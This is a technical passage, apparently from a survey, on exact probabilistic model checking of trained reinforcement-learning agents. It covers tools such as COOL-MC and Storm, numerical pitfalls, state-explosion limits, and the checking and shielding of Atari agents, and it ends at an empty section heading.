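At cell 4 the agent moves left into the edge of the grid. This looks odd, but it keeps the agent out of the hole at 5, because a slip can then only take it up or down. With choices like this, the agent reaches cell 9 with probability 1. It can then slip from 9 to 10 and from there to 6, which has a hole on either side. All the falls happen when it moves left from 6 into the hole at 5. The builder never adds the holes at 7, 11 and 12, so the chain has 14 states instead of 17.

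Gross and colleagues write that an agent that gets down from 9 stays safe from then on. This can't be quite right. At 13, three of the four actions can lead into the hole at 12. The fourth, moving right, can send the agent back up to 9, and from there it may reach 6. The probability of reaching the frisbee from 13 is 15/17, or about 0.88.

The map also helps to decide whether more training is worthwhile. The policy above reaches the frisbee from the start with probability 14/17, and solving the full MDP shows that no policy does better. A policy that always chooses up in the top row has probability 0 of falling into the water, but it never goes near the frisbee. The training record makes the agent look much worse. Its best average reward over 100 episodes was 0.56, which is a success rate because the reward is 1 for reaching the frisbee and 0 otherwise. This rate is lower than 14/17 probably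 because the agent still took at least a tenth of its actions at random and Gym cuts episodes short.

### Policies that choose at random

The 2022 version of COOL-MC reduced every policy to its most likely action in each state. Gross and Spieker removed this restriction in 2024 by changing the builder in two places. The builder now follows every action with nonzero probability under the policy, then merges the actions into single transitions using the averaging formula from the first section.

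For example, an agent in state A might choose up with probability 0.3 and down with probability 0.7. Up leads to B with probability 0.2 and to C with probability 0.8. Down leads to C with probability 0.4 and to D with probability 0.6. The chain then goes from A to B with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and to D with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Both actions can lead to C, so the chain goes there with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52.

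Gross and Spieker compared the method with two baselines. One keeps only the most likely actions, as before, and the other ignores the policy and checks the full MDP. Each cell below gives the result, the number of states and the total time.

| Query | Most likely actions | Whole policy | Full MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: gets across the road | 0.7; 123; 2.5 s | 0.7; 496; 11 s | 1.0; 496; 0.06 s |
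| Freeway: turns back to the start | 1.0; 21; 0.5 s | 1.0; 272; 6 s | 1.0; 272; 0.07 s |
| Crazy Climber: collides | 0.0; 8,192; 146 s | 1.0; 40,960; 1,313 s | 1.0; 40,960; 0.4 s |
| Avoidance: collides within 100 steps | 0.84; 625; 1.5 s | 0.84; 15,625; 1,325 s | 1.0; 15,625; 2.0 s |

In every row, the chain for the whole policy has exactly as many states as the full MDP. The networks were trained with PPO, a common algorithm, and such networks normally give every action a nonzero probability. The builder therefore can't leave out any states, which removes the main advantage of building only the reachable ones. Merging the actions still reduces the number of transitions, from 1,529,185 to 892,165 in Avoidance.

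The full MDP was also much faster to check because this required no network queries, but the results only bound what a policy could do.

In Avoidance, an agent on a grid has to dodge two moving obstacles. The first column gives 625 states for this task. Two obstacles can be placed on a grid of 25 cells in 25 × 25 = 625 ways, so the agent probably stays in a single cell when it follows its most likely actions. A developer might want to know this even if the collision probability were acceptable.

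Which chain to build depends on how the deployed agent chooses its actions. If it always takes the most likely action, the small chain is correct. If it draws actions at random, only the large chain describes it, and the small one can be very wrong, as it was for Crazy Climber.

### Agents that take turns

The same builder can handle several agents if only one acts at a time. Gross (2025), in *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking*, adds a variable `turn` to the PRISM model. A wrapper reads this variable and passes the state to the network whose turn it is, so the builder can treat the agents as one policy.

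One of the test games is a simplified Pokémon battle between two trained agents. When both agents have five hit points and no healing potions left, the first wins with probability 0.34 and the second with probability 0.66. With 20 hit points and one potion, the chain has 6,720 states, while the full MDP ran out of memory with a model of 31,502,736 states. For a battle from the beginning, with 100 hit points, the full MDP also ran out of memory, and the chain was still unfinished after 24 hours.

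In a second game, in which each agent repeatedly picks one of two slot machines, the full MDP could be checked with at most 23 agents. Gross checked chains with more than 100 agents. This comparison overstates how well the method scales, because the trained agents behave so predictably that the chain for 100 agents has only 100 states and 100 transitions. This chain still took 296 seconds, about three seconds per state, compared with a tenth of a second per state for 25 agents. The bottleneck here is the queries rather than memory. The method also keeps only each agent's most likely action, so the warning from Crazy Climber also applies to these results.

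### MoGym

MoGym, another tool from 2022, also lets an agent train on a formal model and then checks the trained agent, but it does so by sampling. It is part of Momba, a Python library for formal models written in JANI, an exchange format that Storm also reads. MoGym presents the model to the agent as a Gym environment and derives the reward from the property. By default, the agent receives 100 for reaching the goal, −100 for a dead end or an invalid action, and 0 for any other step.

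For verification, MoGym estimates the probability from simulated episodes, so it stores no chain and its result has a margin of error. It accepts either a PyTorch network or any Python function that returns an action, so like COOL-MC it treats the policy as a black box. It does not give a probability for every state, because each estimate applies only to the state where the episodes began.

MoGym only supports "until" properties, while COOL-MC supports PCTL more broadly and can also analyse permissive policies, which allow several actions in a state. A practical drawback of MoGym is that its sampling engine comes from the Modest Toolset, which is not open source, according to Momba's documentation. PyDSMC, a later tool by Gros and colleagues, some of whom also worked on MoGym, does not need a formal model.

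### How Storm solves the chain, and where numbers can mislead

The method from the first section, which repeatedly recomputes each state's value from the values of its successors, is called value iteration. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes variants of it as the default in both PRISM and Storm. A loose tolerance can stop it too early, as in the walkway example, and so can a strict one if the chain moves slowly.

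Suppose that each day a pump breaks down with probability 0.0000005 and is retired with the same probability. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the probability that it ever breaks down is 0.5. After one round of value iteration, the computed probability has risen from 0 to only 0.0000005. A solver that stops when the change is below 0.000001 would stop there and return a probability a million times too low. If the solver instead divides the change by the current value and applies the same threshold, it stops after about 700,000 rounds and returns 0.25, still only half the true value.

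For a safety property, this error is dangerous because value iteration approaches the probability of an accident from below, and so underestimates it. Hartmanns (2021), in *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic*, recounts that tools used this stopping rule for roughly a decade, until Haddad and Monmege showed in 2014 that it gives no guarantee of how close the result is to the true value.

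Interval iteration remedies this by approaching the probability from above as well as below. It keeps two values for each state, a lower one that starts at 0 and an upper one that starts at 1, and updates both with the same equations. The true probability always lies between them, so the solver can stop when the gap is small enough. The upper values converge to the true probabilities only if the solver first fixes the value at 0 for every state that can never reach the target. For an MDP, the solver must also merge groups of states where a policy could cycle forever.

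On the walkway, the interval for the probability of falling from start is 0.05 to 0.1 after two rounds and 0.0525 to 0.055 after four. The limit of 0.051 lies inside the first interval, so the result is still open after two rounds. After four, the lower bound exceeds the limit, so the property is false. If the limit still lies inside the interval when the solver stops, the only correct result is "unknown". Hartmanns found that none of PRISM, Storm and mcsta (the Modest Toolset's model checker) appeared to check for this.

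Guaranteed bounds can take a long time to compute. For the pump, interval iteration needs about 14 million rounds to bring the gap below one in a million, though most models need fewer. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) introduced a faster method with the same kind of guarantee and tested it in Storm on 130 combinations of model and property. Its quickest variant was about as fast as ordinary value iteration. In Storm, the option `--sound` requests a method with guaranteed bounds.

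The guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, but Storm normally stores numbers with only about 16 significant digits and rounds the rest. Hartmanns built a small chain in which the probability of reaching a target is 0.5 plus 10⁻¹⁸, and checked whether that probability is at most 0.5. Storm 1.6.4 wrongly returned true, both by default and with `--sound`. Only `--exact`, which calculates with fractions, returned false. Exact fractions are too slow for large models, so Hartmanns instead made mcsta round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which keeps the true probability inside the interval despite the rounding. On his chain, this method returns "unknown" instead of a wrong answer.

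The programs themselves can still have bugs. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, mention a published algorithm with a small omission that shows up in only one of 78 benchmark models. They wrote a version of interval iteration with a computer-checked proof of correctness, covering everything from the mathematics down to the rounding, and built it into mcsta. It runs about as fast as the leading tools. COOL-MC uses Storm, so the proof does not apply to it, and the proof would not cover COOL-MC's own builder even if it used mcsta.

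A difference of 10⁻¹⁸ is irrelevant when the probabilities in the model are themselves estimates. Early stopping matters more, because people want to check small risks that are repeated over a long time. For a chain of a few thousand states, rerunning the query with `--exact` and comparing the results takes little computation. If the policy chooses actions at random, the result is exact only for the network's printed action probabilities, which are also rounded.

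### What to record

A result is hard to reproduce from a paper's text alone. For example, Gross and colleagues print the taxi's rewards as positive numbers, so anyone who retrained the taxi from those formulas would reward it for wasting time. But the rewards they list for the trained taxis are below −1,200, and the later study with language models gives the same formulas with minus signs.

The policy needs the most careful record. Another user needs both the file with the network's weights and the code that turns a state into the network's input, since putting two features in the wrong order changes the policy. The record should also state whether the checker used the policy's most likely action or its whole distribution over actions. Seeds matter for training, and for any policy that might otherwise choose different actions when queried twice in the same state. The 2022 paper sets the seeds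 of NumPy, PyTorch and Storm to 128 and lists the layers, learning rate and number of episodes for each agent. COOL-MC also logs every experiment with MLflow, a program for managing machine-learning runs.

The record should include the PRISM file and the values of its constants, such as the size of the tank. It should also give the formula exactly as the user typed it, the definitions of its labels, and Storm's version and options, because defaults can change between versions. Several of the studies above used a development build of version 1.7.1, while Storm's website announced version 1.13.0 in May 2026.

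Comparing the numbers of states and transitions is a quick way to check whether a chain has been reproduced correctly. Someone who rebuilds the Frozen Lake chain and gets 14 states but 36 transitions has a different policy or a different environment, even if the probability still rounds to 0.18. It is best to publish small chains in full, with the action chosen in each state. Storm can read a list of states and transitions directly, so others can repeat the calculation without running the network.

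## Where exact checking runs out of room

Every variable added to a model multiplies the number of possible states by the number of values that variable can take. This is called state explosion. The taxi model on the four-cell road has 264 possible states, and ten more true/false variables would raise that to about 270,000. An exact check has to store every state the agent can reach, so estimating their number before training is worthwhile.

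### Collision avoidance on growing grids

The 2022 tool paper gives the clearest data on COOL-MC's limits. Gross and colleagues checked the task with two moving obstacles on increasingly large grids, using a laptop with 8 GB of memory. The agent and the two obstacles have two coordinates each, so an n × n grid allows n⁶ placements.

| Grid | States in the chain | Transitions | Build time | States per second | Checking time |
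|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 1,000,000 | 29,256,683 | 3,106 s | 322 | 226 s |
| 11 × 11 | 1,771,561 | 52,433,826 | 3,909 s | 453 | 314 s |
| 12 × 12 | 2,985,984 | 89,198,366 | 6,619 s | 451 | failed |

COOL-MC took almost two hours to build the chain at 12 × 12, and the check then failed. Without a policy, Storm ran out of memory at 10 × 10, where the full MDP has 1,077,628 states and 118,595,768 transitions.

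The series tests how model checking scales and is not a safety result. Storm computed an expected 471 steps before a collision on the 10 × 10 grid and 546 on the 11 × 11 grid. But the paper's appendix lists training constants for a 5 × 5 grid on which the agent always moves as intended. On the larger grids, it stays put with probability 0.1. If the appendix is right, the network received coordinates that never occurred in training.

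### Estimating the size of a chain

The number of states is at most the product of the number of values each variable can take, and any variable determined by the others can be left out. In Gross's model of three bridges, the product over all variables is 1,848,000, but the position in the four-year budget cycle follows from the year, and one flag only marks the first step. Leaving out these two variables reduces the product to 231,000, much closer to the MDP's actual 156,579 states.

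Constraints between variables can matter even more. The variables in Gross's platelet model allow 12.4 billion combinations, but the MDP has only 1,684,220 states, largely because the blood bank can't order more than fits into its total capacity.

The number of transitions per state is roughly the product of the number of outcomes for each chance event. The collision model seems to let each obstacle move in one of four directions, while the agent either moves or stays put. That gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 successors for most states. The measured averages are 29 to 30 because some outcomes coincide near the walls. The bridge chain has 8.2 transitions per state, about what two possible outcomes per bridge each year would give.

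Memory use depends more on the number of transitions than on the number of states. The platelet MDP has more states than the 10 × 10 collision MDP but only a sixth as many transitions, and Storm checked it without difficulty, though on a machine with 16 GB of memory.

The 11 × 11 chain fitted into 8 GB, so Storm and COOL-MC together needed at most about 150 bytes per transition, which is a cautious allowance for planning. A bare list of transitions would need only 16 bytes per transition (8 for a state number and 8 for a probability), or 1.4 GB for the whole 12 × 12 chain. But the builder also needs a table to recognise states it has already seen, and the checker needs working copies of the transitions. These copies probably explain why the build succeeded at 12 × 12 but the check failed.

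With 150 bytes per transition and 450 states per second, other versions of the task would need roughly the following:

| Version | States | Transitions | Memory | Build time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 12, two obstacles | 3 million | 89 million | 13 GB | 1.8 hours |
| 15 × 15, two obstacles | 11 million | 340 million | 51 GB | 7 hours |
| 20 × 20, two obstacles | 64 million | 1.9 billion | 290 GB | 40 hours |
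| 10 × 10, three obstacles | 100 million | 12 billion | 1.8 TB | 62 hours |

A bigger computer helps very little, because doubling the width of the grid takes 64 times the memory. With twice the memory, the grid can be only 12% wider. Adding a third obstacle multiplies the number of states by 100 and the number of transitions by about 400, because the obstacle adds two coordinates and has four possible moves.

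Most models have a constant that sets their size, so a user can also build the chain for a few small values of it and extrapolate. In the collision series, this works very well for the number of states but less reliably for build time. From 10 × 10 to 11 × 11, the states grew by 77% and the build time by only 26%, while from 11 × 11 to 12 × 12 both grew by 69%.

### How much a fixed policy saves

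These estimates assume that the agent can reach every combination. Often it can't, and the saving varies enormously.

| Model | States in the MDP | States in the chain | Reduction in states | Reduction in transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 1.08-fold | 4.1-fold |
| Bridges | 156,579 | 27,856 | 5.6-fold | 224-fold |
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 34-fold | 78-fold |
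| Platelets | 1,684,220 | 5,209 | 323-fold | 485-fold |

In collision avoidance, fixing the policy removed only 7% of the states, and probably not because of how the agent behaves. The resulting chain has exactly 10⁶ states, which suggests that every arrangement of the three objects is reachable. If so, the extra states in the MDP differ only in some auxiliary variable. The number of transitions fell about fourfold because the policy picks one of four actions in each state.

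The taxi, by contrast, moves only as its policy directs, so most combinations of position and fuel never occur. In the platelet problem, demand is random every day, but the policy presumably keeps the stock within a narrow range. The saving therefore depends on how much of the state space remains reachable through the environment's randomness once the policy is fixed.

This suggests a lower estimate as well as an upper one. Some variables change whatever the agent does, and the chain will usually contain most of their combinations. The two obstacles alone have n⁴ arrangements, or 10,000 on the 10 × 10 grid, so a collision chain should have between n⁴ and n⁶ states. Gross and Spieker's 625-state chain on a 5 × 5 grid is at the lower end of this range, and the chains in the 2022 series are at the upper end.

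The upper estimate applies to a PPO policy that samples its actions. The number of states also depends on the property. The bridge chain has 27,856 states when the query is about a bridge failing, but 5,174 when it is about a bridge getting into poor condition.

### Where the build time goes

In the collision series, building the chain took more than ten times as long as checking it. The network probably doesn't account for most of the 2.2 milliseconds spent on each state. It has four layers of 512 neurons and needs roughly 800,000 multiplications per query, which a laptop can do in well under a millisecond. The rest is probably overhead, since Storm has to call a Python function that converts the state into the network's input and the network's output back into an action. On the same laptop, the two Atari-like models took about 12 and 21 milliseconds per state.

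The bridge study contains stronger evidence that the Python code affects checking time. Its ordinary checks took 1.3 to 2.1 milliseconds per state. Gross repeated one of them with the input altered so that the network always received the same position in the budget cycle. The chains were similar in size, but the time rose to 88 to 98 milliseconds per state, and a check that had taken under a minute now took 30 to 42 minutes. Gross doesn't explain the slowdown, but the network was the same, so the likely cause is the code that rewrites the input before each query.

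A builder could reduce the overhead by sending a few thousand waiting states through the network together. COOL-MC's published algorithm doesn't do this.

When the policy is a language model, querying it becomes the bottleneck. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb needed 678 seconds for a chain of 691 states with the model llama3.2:3b. At about one second per state, the 10 × 10 collision chain would take more than eleven days. Models that write out their reasoning can be much slower. With deepseek-r1:1.5b, the smallest model tested, the 17 states of Frozen Lake took 15,276 seconds, or about 15 minutes per state. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb stopped that model's run on a stock-trading task after five hours. At these sizes, memory is not a constraint, and a faster model checker would not help.

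Building the chain takes so much computation that it makes sense to save the result. Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues (2026), in *UMB*, introduce a binary file format for this, which PRISM, Storm and mcsta can all read. If a chain is too big to check on a laptop, a user could then move it to a larger machine without querying the network again. The older text formats can also store a chain, but they are very slow to read and write for large models.

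### Why decision diagrams combine badly with a neural network

Model checkers have long used decision diagrams to handle models with far more states than they could list. A decision diagram stores a set of states as a graph of yes/no questions about the binary digits of the variables, and it stores identical parts of the graph only once.

For example, suppose a diagram represents the condition that the agent and one obstacle are in the same cell of a 16 × 16 grid. The two objects can be placed in 65,536 ways, but the diagram only compares eight pairs of binary digits. It needs 24 questions if the two digits in each pair are tested one after the other. On a 32 × 32 grid there are over a million arrangements, and the diagram needs 30 questions. Transitions compress in the same way. A rule such as "the obstacle moves one cell to the left" applies wherever the agent is, so the diagram stores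 it only once.

The compression works because PRISM models consist of short rules that mention few variables, but a neural network's choice of action can depend on all the variables together. Changing the fuel level by one unit may change the action in one cell but not in the next, so the diagram needs separate branches for the two cells. In the worst case, the diagram is as large as the full list of states.

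A trained policy may not be as regular as its environment. The three bridges in Gross's model follow the same rules, but the trained network is mostly sensitive to the condition of the first one. Its most common joint action is minor maintenance on two bridges and major maintenance on the third.

Algorithms for decision diagrams process whole sets of states at once, using the formulas in the model. A network treated as a black box provides no formula, only an action for each state. Building a diagram of the policy therefore requires first querying the network state by state, which is already the slow step.

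A policy that follows a few simple rules could still have a small diagram. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* describes how five neurons can exactly encode a rule such as "if the first variable is at least 3 and the second at least 2, choose this action". If a network consisted of a handful of such rules and the user knew them, the user could put them directly into the PRISM model, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee that such rules exist.

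Checkers have moved away from relying on decision diagrams, and Andriushchenko and colleagues write that checkers now very often list every state and transition in memory. COOL-MC therefore gives up less than it might seem. But Storm can also use decision diagrams, and Gross and colleagues don't report trying them on the full collision MDP. Storm failed at 10 × 10 without a policy, but it might do better with diagrams.

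### Building only part of the chain

Another way to save memory is to stop building the chain before it is complete, leaving some states unexpanded. Let L be the probability that a run reaches the bad event before any unexpanded state, and let q be the probability that it reaches an unexpanded state first. The true probability of the bad event then lies between L and L + q, whatever happens after a run reaches an unexpanded state.

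Under its simple policy, the taxi always finishes both jobs if it has at most one traffic jam. It has a second jam with probability 0.2639. If the builder stops at the second jam, it needs only 27 of the chain's 81 states to show that the probability of being stranded is between 0 and 0.2639. This proves `P<=0.3 [ F "stranded" ]`, but it can't prove or refute a limit of 0.05, which lies between the two bounds.

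*Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms* (Brázdil, Chatterjee, Chmelik and colleagues, 2014) presents a method for choosing which states to build. It keeps a lower and an upper bound for every state. It simulates a run from the initial state until the outcome is settled, then goes back along the run and recomputes each state's bounds from those of its successors. It repeats these two steps until the bounds at the initial state are close enough. The simulated runs reach likely states early and often.

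The method was designed for MDPs, where the simulation also has to choose actions. To find the highest possible probability, it always picks the action with the highest upper bound. Untried actions have an upper bound of 1, so the method doesn't rule out a good action just because it hasn't tried it. A trained policy already determines the action in each state, and the network only has to be queried for the states the simulation visits.

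The bounds are certain even though the runs are random, because they come from the model's exact probabilities. As with interval iteration, they may never meet if the agent can cycle forever within a group of states. The 2014 proof of convergence assumes this cannot happen. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, the extended version from 2024, also corrects errors in the original.

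Partial exploration helps most when runs spend most of their time in a few states, or when a short time limit keeps distant states out of reach. It works poorly for collision avoidance without a time limit. If a tenth of the arrangements were still unexplored, and the agent and obstacles visited all arrangements about equally often, about 98% of runs would reach an unexplored arrangement before a collision, given an average of 471 steps to a collision. The bounds would then be nearly useless even with 90% of the chain in memory.

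COOL-MC's published algorithm doesn't include this method, so it also builds extremely unlikely states. It built 27,033 states to compute the bridge policy's probability of using up its budget, which is about one in a million. A user who only wanted to know whether the probability was below 1% could probably have stopped much sooner.

### The largest chains so far

The chains published since 2022 are much smaller than the collision chains. Among the 2025 language-model study and the 2026 sepsis, platelet, bridge and weight-writing studies, the bridge study has the largest. With a slightly higher budget, its chain has 27,987 states and 219,568 transitions, and the whole check took 55.9 seconds on a machine with 16 GB of memory. One run with an altered input produced a chain with slightly fewer states but 238,850 transitions, and took 2,540 seconds. The 11 × 11 collision chain had 63 times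 as many states as the first of these two chains and about 220 times as many transitions as the second.

These studies show no sign that the limit has moved, but they were not designed to find it. In the sepsis, platelet and bridge studies, Storm could also check the full MDP, so building only the reachable states saved memory but wasn't necessary. The weight-writing study used MDPs of at most 16,496 states and lists the numbers of states and transitions as limits of the method, as Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb did a year earlier.

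Building speed has hardly changed either. The bridge study took 1.3 to 2.1 milliseconds per state, only slightly less than the 2.2 milliseconds for the larger collision grids in 2022, and the computers were different. Rerunning the collision series on a current machine would allow a direct comparison. Assuming 150 bytes per transition, the 12 × 12 chain needs about 13 GB, so it should just fit into the 16 GB that the later studies used.

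## What has been checked for Atari agents

Games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the 1970s and 1980s, are a standard benchmark in reinforcement learning. Agents usually play them through the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which runs the original game programs in an emulator of the console's hardware.

Two exact checks of Atari agents used different versions of the games. COOL-MC's 2022 benchmarks include small PRISM models based on James Bond and Crazy Climber. A 2021 study ran agents on the real games in the emulator and used neither COOL-MC nor PRISM.

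### The PRISM models of James Bond and Crazy Climber

In the James Bond model by Gross and colleagues, the screen is an image with three rows of six pixels, plus one extra value needed to make the PRISM code work. The agent can jump, shoot or let time pass. It earns rewards by shooting helicopters and collecting diamonds, and the episode ends if it falls into a radioactive pixel. Crazy Climber also uses a small image. The player climbs a wall while objects fall from above, earns one point per level and must avoid the right side of the wall, where the windows are unstable.

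| | James Bond | Crazy Climber |
|---|---|---|
| States in the MDP | 172,032 | 57,344 |
| Transitions in the MDP | 3,182,592 | 499,712 |
| States in the induced chain | 159,744 | 8,193 |
| Transitions in the induced chain | 1,105,920 | 32,772 |
| Time to build the chain | 1,997 s | 175 s |
| Probability that the episode ends within 15 steps | 0.23 | 0 |

Fifteen steps is a short limit. If the risk per step in James Bond were constant, the total probability would be about 0.82 within 100 steps. The result for Crazy Climber probably holds for longer games. Its chain has exactly four transitions per state on average, while a final state would have only one, so the agent probably can't reach a final state. This agrees with Gross and Spieker's later result for a policy restricted to its most likely actions.

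Both numbers describe agents playing in models of the games, not in the real games. The Atari screen has 210 × 160 = 33,600 pixels, so a network trained on 18 pixels could not accept a real screen as input. Gross and colleagues call both models abstractions of the games, but they don't prove that a probability computed in the model bounds the corresponding probability in the real game. The benchmarks are still evidence that COOL-MC can check a policy whose input is an image.

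### Checking agents on the real games

In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) took agents trained by other researchers and followed them through the real games. They ranked 29 algorithms by how often each placed in the top five on a game, kept the best ones for which trained agents were available, and added the older DQN for comparison. This gave seven agents from five algorithms (A3C, Ape-X, DQN, IQN and Rainbow), apparently because some algorithms had more than one implementation.

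Giacobbe and colleagues then wrote 43 safety properties, each of which requires that the game never enters a certain kind of unsafe state. In PCTL, this is `P>=1 [ G !"unsafe" ]`. The labels for unsafe states could in principle have come from the console's memory, but they found it difficult to work out what the bytes mean, even for simple properties. Many of the labels therefore use the number of lives that ALE reports and mark a state as unsafe if the player has just lost one. Others use the score. In Boxing, for example, an opponent wins by knockout after 100 hits, so the label adds up the points the agent has lost.

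The remaining labels are computed from the pixels on the screen. In Assault, the player loses a life when hit by an enemy's shot or when the gun overheats from firing too often. Telling the two apart requires checking the heat bar in the corner of the screen. Giacobbe and colleagues write that pixel labels took by far the most work and are the most prone to mistakes.

The properties vary greatly in difficulty, and Giacobbe and colleagues call their choice highly subjective. Even a very good player would violate one Bowling property, which treats every throw that isn't a strike as unsafe. At the other extreme are "shallow" properties, where the player could always have prevented a violation by acting differently within the last ten frames. Not overheating in Assault is one, because the player only has to stop firing. "Minimal" properties are those an agent must satisfy to reach even 10% of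 a human's score, such as hitting at least one pin in Bowling.

Each agent played each game from 30 starting states, for up to five minutes per run. An agent counted as satisfying a property only if all 30 runs were safe. Across seven agents and 43 properties, the property held in 72 of 301 combinations, or 24%. All seven agents violated 24 of the properties, including the one about overheating, and only four held for all seven. Some agents satisfied properties that people find hard, such as never losing a life.

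In most combinations, either all 30 runs were safe or none were. Every agent was safe in fewer than half of its runs overall. These figures don't fit the paper's conclusion that most agents satisfy most properties most of the time.

Safety and reward had a correlation of 0.69, so agents with higher scores tended to be safer. Each accounts for just under half of the variance in the other. Part of the correlation arises because many labels depend on lives or points, which affect the score directly. The correlation therefore doesn't show that training for a higher score would remove the violations.

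The study's counts are slightly inconsistent. The full paper gives the number of games as 31 in its introduction and 30 later. In the shorter conference version, Giacobbe and colleagues count 42 properties, 31 games and six agents, and they define minimal properties differently, as those that agents acting at random satisfy more than half the time. Every agent violated 24 properties in both versions, so these differences don't affect the main finding.

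### Why this was feasible

An Atari game is deterministic once it has started, so the same state and action always lead to the same next state. The trained agents were deterministic too. Runs differed only in how many frames ALE sent "no operation" (no-op) actions before the agent took over, so each start led to exactly one run. At 60 frames per second, five minutes is 18,000 frames, so 30 starts require at most 540,000 frames.

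The induced chain branches only once, into 30 starts, each followed by a single sequence of states. If all starts are equally likely, the probability of a violation is the number of unsafe runs divided by 30, so there are no equations to solve.

The check also doesn't have to store states or recognise repeated ones, so it can use the emulator as a black box. It can handle agents that observe several frames or have a memory, both of which are a problem for COOL-MC.

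### Do 30 starts amount to a proof?

For a fixed game program, emulator, random seed and network, a property that holds in all 30 runs is proved for those starts and for five minutes of play, because no other runs are possible under these conditions. But the conditions are narrow. ALE's usual procedure sends 0 to 30 no-ops, which is 31 possibilities if both ends count, while the study's formal definition includes only 0 to 29.

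The seed matters because Stella, the emulator inside ALE, fills the console's memory with random values at the start and normally takes the seed from the system clock. Fixing the seed may not remove all the randomness. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) reports an example from a comparison of two new emulators with Xitari, a relative of Stella that DeepMind released with DQN. The demo of one game draws random numbers from extra memory in the cartridge, which Xitari filled using the clock instead of the seed, so the demo looked different every time. The difference appeared only on the screen, so comparing the console's main memory did not reveal it. An agent that chooses its actions from the screen image could then follow a different path on every run.

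The 30 starts are only a sample if they are meant to represent every situation in which an agent might begin. If they had been chosen at random, 30 safe runs would still be compatible with a violation probability of up to 9.5%, at 95% confidence. The study instead used successive moments of the same opening, so this limit may be too low.

The 229 failures are much stronger evidence than the 72 passes. A single unsafe run disproves a property if the label is correct, and an agent that fails under one fixed seed also fails the stricter requirement of being safe under all seeds. The failures therefore support the study's main conclusion well, but the passes are weak evidence of safety under other conditions.

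### How random actions multiply the runs

Researchers usually don't want a deterministic game, because an agent could memorise a sequence of moves that works. ALE and Gym therefore add randomness by changing the actions that reach the emulator. Giacobbe and colleagues list four common methods.

| Method | What it does | Effect on the number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| No-ops | sends up to 30 idle actions before the agent takes over | one run per number of no-ops |
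| Human starts | replays a recorded human opening first | one run per recording |
| Random frame skips | repeats each action for 3, 4 or 5 frames, with equal probability | up to three times as many at every decision |
| Sticky actions | repeats the previous action with a fixed probability, often 25%, in every frame | up to twice as many in every frame |

Sticky actions allow up to 2^k different histories after k frames. That is about a million after 20 frames and a billion after 30 (half a second of play).

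The real number of histories is often smaller, because repeating an action makes no difference if the agent wanted the same action again. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, an agent that always chose "up" would have only one history. If an agent changes its action once, the change can be delayed by any number of frames, so the number of histories grows linearly with the time since the change. It grows exponentially if the agent keeps changing its action.

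Histories can also merge. For example, a Pong paddle that starts moving one frame late may still stop at the same wall. But a model builder can treat two histories as one state only if they match in everything that affects the future, including the console's whole memory, its registers and timers, the last action, and the earlier frames that the network still observes.

The console has 128 bytes (1,024 bits) of memory, which limits the number of states to 2^1024, or about 10^308. This limit is too high to be useful. The relevant number is how many of those states a particular agent can reach, and nobody seems to have published it for any real game with sticky actions.

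Partial exploration, which leaves out unlikely histories, doesn't help if the histories never merge. In the worst case, where every frame branches, the most likely history of the first second has a probability of 0.75^60, or about three in a hundred million. Partial exploration would have to cover an enormous number of histories before the bounds became informative.

Sticky actions also make the study's properties too strict. They can repeat an action any number of times, so a basketball player in Double Dunk who runs towards the edge of the court has a tiny chance of being unable to turn around. Almost any agent would then violate the property that it never steps out of bounds. It would be more sensible to limit the probability of stepping out of bounds, as in `P<=0.001 [ F "out_of_bounds" ]`. But checking that limit requires the total probability of all unsafe runs, whereas one unsafe run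 is enough to refute the original property.

### The look-ahead shield

Giacobbe and colleagues also used the emulator to correct the agents while they played. Their "bounded-prescience shield" runs the game ahead for a fixed number of steps, H, before each action, and then returns the emulator to the present. It works as follows:

```
for each action a, from the agent's favourite to its least favourite:
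    if some sequence of H steps that begins with a stays safe:
        play a and stop
play the agent's favourite action
```

The last line applies only if every sequence leads to an unsafe state. To save time, the shield tries the agent's own choices first, and tries others only if those lead to a violation. It also saves unsafe sequences for use in later steps.

The paper's introduction describes a shield that allows an action only if all its continuations are safe, but the formal definition requires only one safe continuation. In a deterministic game, one is enough to keep the agent safe for the next H steps because the shield can also choose the later actions. With sticky actions, one might not be enough because the game could depart from the safe sequence.

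Giacobbe and colleagues tested the shield with H = 5 on DQN and IQN agents from the same 30 starts. Both agents then satisfied all the shallow properties without further training. The shield also repaired some harder properties that an agent had already satisfied in most runs.

The shield did not help with most properties, however. DQN violated 26 of the 43 properties in every run, both with and without the shield, and IQN violated 21. In the conference version's chart of its six agents, the number of properties that every agent violates falls only from 24 to 22 with the shield.

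The shielded agents scored only slightly higher on average. Giacobbe and colleagues suggest that training doesn't prevent the violations because an agent gains little by avoiding them. This comparison seems to be better evidence of the relation between reward and safety than the correlation of 0.69, because the same agents played with and without the shield.

The number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps the shield looks ahead. Atari has 18 possible actions, so five steps allow 18^5 = 1,889,568 sequences and ten steps allow 3.6 trillion. The shield rarely has to try them all, because unsafe states are uncommon and the agent's own choices are usually safe for the next few steps. The worst case occurs when no safe sequence exists.

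Bowling is the clearest example of a property the shield cannot enforce. When the ball misses all the pins, the cause is a bad throw hundreds of frames earlier. A shield that looks five steps ahead detects the miss only when the ball has almost reached the pins. No action can change the outcome by then, so the shield lets the agent continue. To prevent the bad throw, it would have to look at least 200 frames ahead. Even if the agent chose an action only every fourth frame, as is common, this would mean 50 decisions and up to 18^50 action sequences, a number with 63 digits.

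The shield also needs an exact copy of the game that it can run ahead and rewind. This is possible for an agent in a simulator but not for a robot on a real road.

### Work since 2021

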